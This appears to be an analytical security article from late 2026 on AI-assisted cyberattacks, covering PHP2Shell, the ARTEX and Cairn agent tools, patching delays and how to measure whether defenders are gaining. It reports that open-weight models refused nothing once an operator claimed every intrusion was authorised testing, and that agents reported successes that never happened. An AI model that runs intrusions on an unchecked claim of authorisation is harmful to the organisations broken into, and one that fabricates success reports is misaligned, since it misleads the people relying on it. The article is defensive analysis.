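PaperCut works much the same way on every server, so an exploit tested on one copy was likely to work on the next. By default, it also runs with the highest privileges on a Windows machine. PHP servers, by contrast, differ in version, build and configuration. Attackers targeting PHP also faced address randomisation, which moves a program's code and data to new places in memory each time it starts.

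Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested five models by giving each a working exploit to adapt to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. The open-weight GLM-5.3 ran code on a local copy but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the exploit's first step.

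This evidence covers only one target, and Hacktron sells AI security work. It is still the most direct evidence so far that the head start mattered in a real emergency, because the models that could do the job came from developers who monitor their users. Hacktron's second explanation, that stolen data is hard to turn into money and prison is a real risk, would hold whatever the models could do.

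The advantage will last only until an open-weight model can do the adaptation, and many servers may still be vulnerable by then. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The PHP project took the unusual step of publishing source code with a minimal fix for three of those versions, but someone still has to build and install it. In November the security company Depthfirst used a frontier model to find another critical PHP flaw, which the maintainers have also patched.

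The small number of confirmed break-ins may also be an undercount. One variant of PHP2Shell reads the server's memory and sends it back to the attacker inside a cookie. That memory can hold passwords and keys from other people's requests, and the attack leaves no malicious file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion piece, argues that many organisations closed their tickets too early, because a patch does not protect passwords that attackers have already stolen. The writer has no count of such thefts, and nobody else seems to have one.

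On balance, PHP2Shell looks like a success for defenders. A vetted researcher using a frontier model found the most serious part of it, a small project that relies heavily on volunteers fixed it, and the expected wave of break-ins did not happen. But the response took 71 days and included a botched release, and many public websites went offline. The difficulty of the exploit may have done as much as the patch to prevent break-ins.

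### One operator, many targets

The FBI has warned twice about ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. Its developer released it in July for authorised testing and removed it from GitHub in October, after criminals and spies had started using it. Copies and a commercial version remain. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, reproduced in RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), malicious use had begun by August. The FBI says ARTEX users stole South Korean financial institutions' data on about 67,000 people and tried to sign in at more than 2,250 customers of a ConnectWise backup service. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

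The second notice, on 5 December, covers this class of tools. The FBI said attackers had used them since at least October against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world, but named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). American officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China rejects the allegation (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

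CrowdStrike reports that from 17 October a spying group it tracks as VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, semiconductor companies and telecoms providers. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), the agents pursued several routes in parallel and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke in and installed malicious software, but the published summary does not give the number of successful break-ins, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

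Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, does give a success rate for a similar campaign that used another open-source tool, Cairn. In August and September an operator, or perhaps a small team, attacked at least 19 organisations within two weeks and got unauthorised access or data at 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The open-weight GLM and DeepSeek models did the work and refused nothing, since the operator had told them that every job was authorised testing. Somebody had also prepared at least one task in advance, because it included a supplier's network addresses and shared passwords.

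Ten out of 19 is a high rate, but the attackers had presumably picked organisations that looked promising, so it is a poor guide to how the average company would fare. The attacks still show that agents using models anyone can download can get into real organisations.

Agents also make a lot of mistakes. Check Point found that ARTEX agents run large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, but fail often and report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Between 3 October and 5 November, agents sent Amazon's decoy servers parts of their own working memory, including records of the campaigns they were running. At these prices, frequent failures hardly matter to attackers, but they may make the agents easier for defenders to notice.

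### How much of the rise is AI

Official counts of attacks rose sharply in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month (fewer than seven a day) in the spring.

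Some of that increase may come from people looking harder and reporting more. A single break-in at a supplier can lead dozens of its customers to report, and firms that read about AI attacks every week are more likely to check their logs. The scare over PHP2Shell cannot explain the Japanese figure, though, because the 16-day period ended before anyone disclosed those flaws. Nippon.com says only that many of the cases are thought to involve AI.

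Counts of attempts are even weaker evidence. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names, and roughly a third of those requests carried labels describing a harmless check by a defender. Some of the labels were presumably false, since the FBI warns that attackers use words such as "authorized" as a disguise. Either way, many of the millions of attempts that Cloudflare counted came from people who were only curious.

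Counts of ARTEX installations have the same weakness. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 control panels open to the internet in early November. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving about 815 that look distinct. Some panels belong to people who test systems with permission.

Old weaknesses account for a large part of the successful break-ins, as the documented campaigns show.

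| Campaign | When (2026) | Confirmed break-ins | Main way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | 11 January to 18 February | More than 600 devices | Exposed management ports, weak passwords, no second factor |
| Cairn | August and September | 10 of at least 19 organisations | Login bypasses, weak passwords, old public flaws |
| PaperCut | 31 August to 2 September | 440 installations | Two flaws with four-day-old patches |
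| VAPOR PANDA | From 17 October | Some of more than 200 organisations | Several routes at once, including web applications, cloud services and email |
| Palo Alto firewalls | From 23 October | 25 servers | Management pages open to the internet, then PHP2Shell |

The first row comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which describes an unsophisticated criminal who used several commercial AI services and exploited no flaws in the firewalls. In a February report on attacks against the edge of company networks, GreyNoise (2026) found that flaws published before 2015 drew four times as much exploitation traffic in late 2025 as flaws from 2023 and 2024. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

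AI is still more than a minor cause of these break-ins. Firewalls with weak passwords have always been vulnerable, but there were never enough skilled attackers to try them all. Agents remove that limit. The criminal who entered 600 firewalls could surely have entered only a few by hand. AI's role is best judged by how many of the break-ins would have happened without it, and for small, badly protected victims the answer is probably not many.

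AI has also increased the number of flaws that defenders know about, but that does not necessarily mean software has become more dangerous. A flaw that a model finds this year may have been there for a decade. Some of the growth in the CVE catalogue comes from finding such old flaws, which is good news, and some comes from all the new code, but the catalogue does not separate the two.

### What 200 exploited flaws can tell us

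Hackaday counted roughly 95,000 CVE entries from this year, and about 200 of them, or 0.2%, are on CISA's list. The total has since grown. The security researcher Jerry Gamblin counted 100,000 entries in the first 322 days of 2026, according to Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026). The catalogue took 18 and a half years to reach its first 100,000.

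An optimist can point out that many more flaws are being found, but the number exploited has not increased to match. Most flaws are minor, hard to reach or not worth an attacker's trouble. PHP2Shell suggests that even a flaw rated critical in widely used software may not have many victims. If so, defenders with little time can fix the listed flaws first and leave most of the others for later without much risk.

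The list may understate the number of flaws attacked, because it includes only those where somebody has noticed and reported an attack. PHP2Shell was added nine days after Amazon recorded the first attempt, even though much of the industry was watching. An attack that reads memory and leaves no file may never be discovered. Attackers have also had hardly any time to exploit flaws published in November, and defenders have had even less time to detect those attacks.

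If defenders notice only one exploited flaw in five, the true number of exploited flaws would be 1,000. That is still only 1% of the catalogue, so the optimist is right that most flaws never matter. But attackers would be using the 800 unnoticed flaws while defenders left them for later, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the list.

The percentage is also a poor measure in itself. If researchers add another 100,000 minor flaws and attackers go on using the same 200, the share halves but nobody is safer. The list counts flaws, not victims, so the two PaperCut flaws make up two entries however many organisations attackers entered through them. It also leaves out the 600 firewalls, since a weak password has no CVE number. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited AI-found flaws at about the same rate as others, a comparison that avoids the first problem but not the other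 two.

### More fixes, slower installation

Software makers are fixing more flaws. Microsoft has released more than 5,100 fixes this year, and open-source maintainers whom Anthropic contacted have patched hundreds of previously unreported flaws.

Customers seem to be getting slower at installing patches. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a large yearly study of data breaches, puts the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit at 43 days, up from 32. If an attacker had an exploit four days after the patch, as happened with the PaperCut flaws, the median organisation would be exposed for 39 days, up from 28. Yearly figures also lag, so these don't reflect any changes this autumn.

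The slowdown has at least two possible explanations. Teams that receive more patches may be falling behind, as the queueing models predict. The mix of flaws may also have changed, because attackers have turned to firewalls and remote-access devices, which are hard to take offline. GreyNoise cites Verizon's finding that exploitation of such devices rose from 3% to 22% of breaches in one year. Automatic updates would help with the first cause but not much with the second.

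When a patch comes too late, the defender has to detect the intruder and shut it out. Agents can go from a print server to full control of a network in five minutes, so a security team that waits until morning to read its alerts is of little use against them. The FBI now recommends automating basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating a machine, and having staff review it afterwards, but still requiring people to approve payments. It also published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but warned that cloud providers reassign addresses, so blocking an old one may cut off someone unconnected to the attacks.

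Defenders often stop too soon as well. An attacker read more than 3.2 million configuration records belonging to customers of the hosting platform Zeabur. Zeabur found that the attacker had used administrator credentials it had failed to replace after an earlier incident in August. A scheduled backup that the attacker could read then included a replacement key, and the attacker was using that key a few hours later.

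### What would separate the two readings

Some evidence supports the view that defenders are gaining. Vetted researchers with frontier models found the year's most alarming flaw and helped get it fixed before attackers could use it widely. The open-weight models in Hacktron's test could not adapt the exploit to a new target, and firewalls, second factors and closed management ports still work. As far as published reports show, none of the campaigns in the table depended on a new flaw discovered by an attacker's AI.

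People who think attackers are gaining can argue that one operator now reaches as many organisations as a large team used to, and that attackers can turn a published patch into a mass campaign within days. The British and Japanese agencies both report more attacks. Nobody has shown that break-ins are falling anywhere.

The two claims are largely compatible because they concern different groups. Software makers with good engineers have benefited from the new models, while schools and small councils have mostly been victims of attacks that used them. To find out which effect is larger, somebody would have to publish figures like these.

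| Measure | If defenders are gaining | If attackers are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of servers still unpatched a week after an urgent fix | Falls from one emergency to the next | Stays level while exploits arrive sooner |
| Break-ins per thousand organisations, under unchanged reporting rules | Holds steady or falls while attempts rise | Rises with the attempts |
| Time from break-in to discovery | Shrinks | Stays long, or victims learn from outsiders |
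| 2026 flaws added to the exploited list during 2027 | Few | Many, with evidence of attacks in 2026 |
| Who first had an exploit for each serious flaw | Usually the maker or a researcher | More and more often an attacker |

The second measure is the most useful, and Japan already comes fairly close to it. Its regulator would need to say how many separate incidents the 830 reports cover, and in how many of those incidents investigators found traces of an AI agent. The third is harder, because an organisation that never discovers a break-in is left out of the average.

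The first is hard to measure from outside, even though companies such as Censys scan the whole internet. After PHP2Shell, the version numbers that servers displayed proved unreliable, and many administrators had switched them off to avoid helping attackers. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on outside scans got misleading answers in both directions. The hosting and cloud companies that install PHP for millions of customers know the real figures, and could publish how many of those servers they had patched on each day after 21 October.
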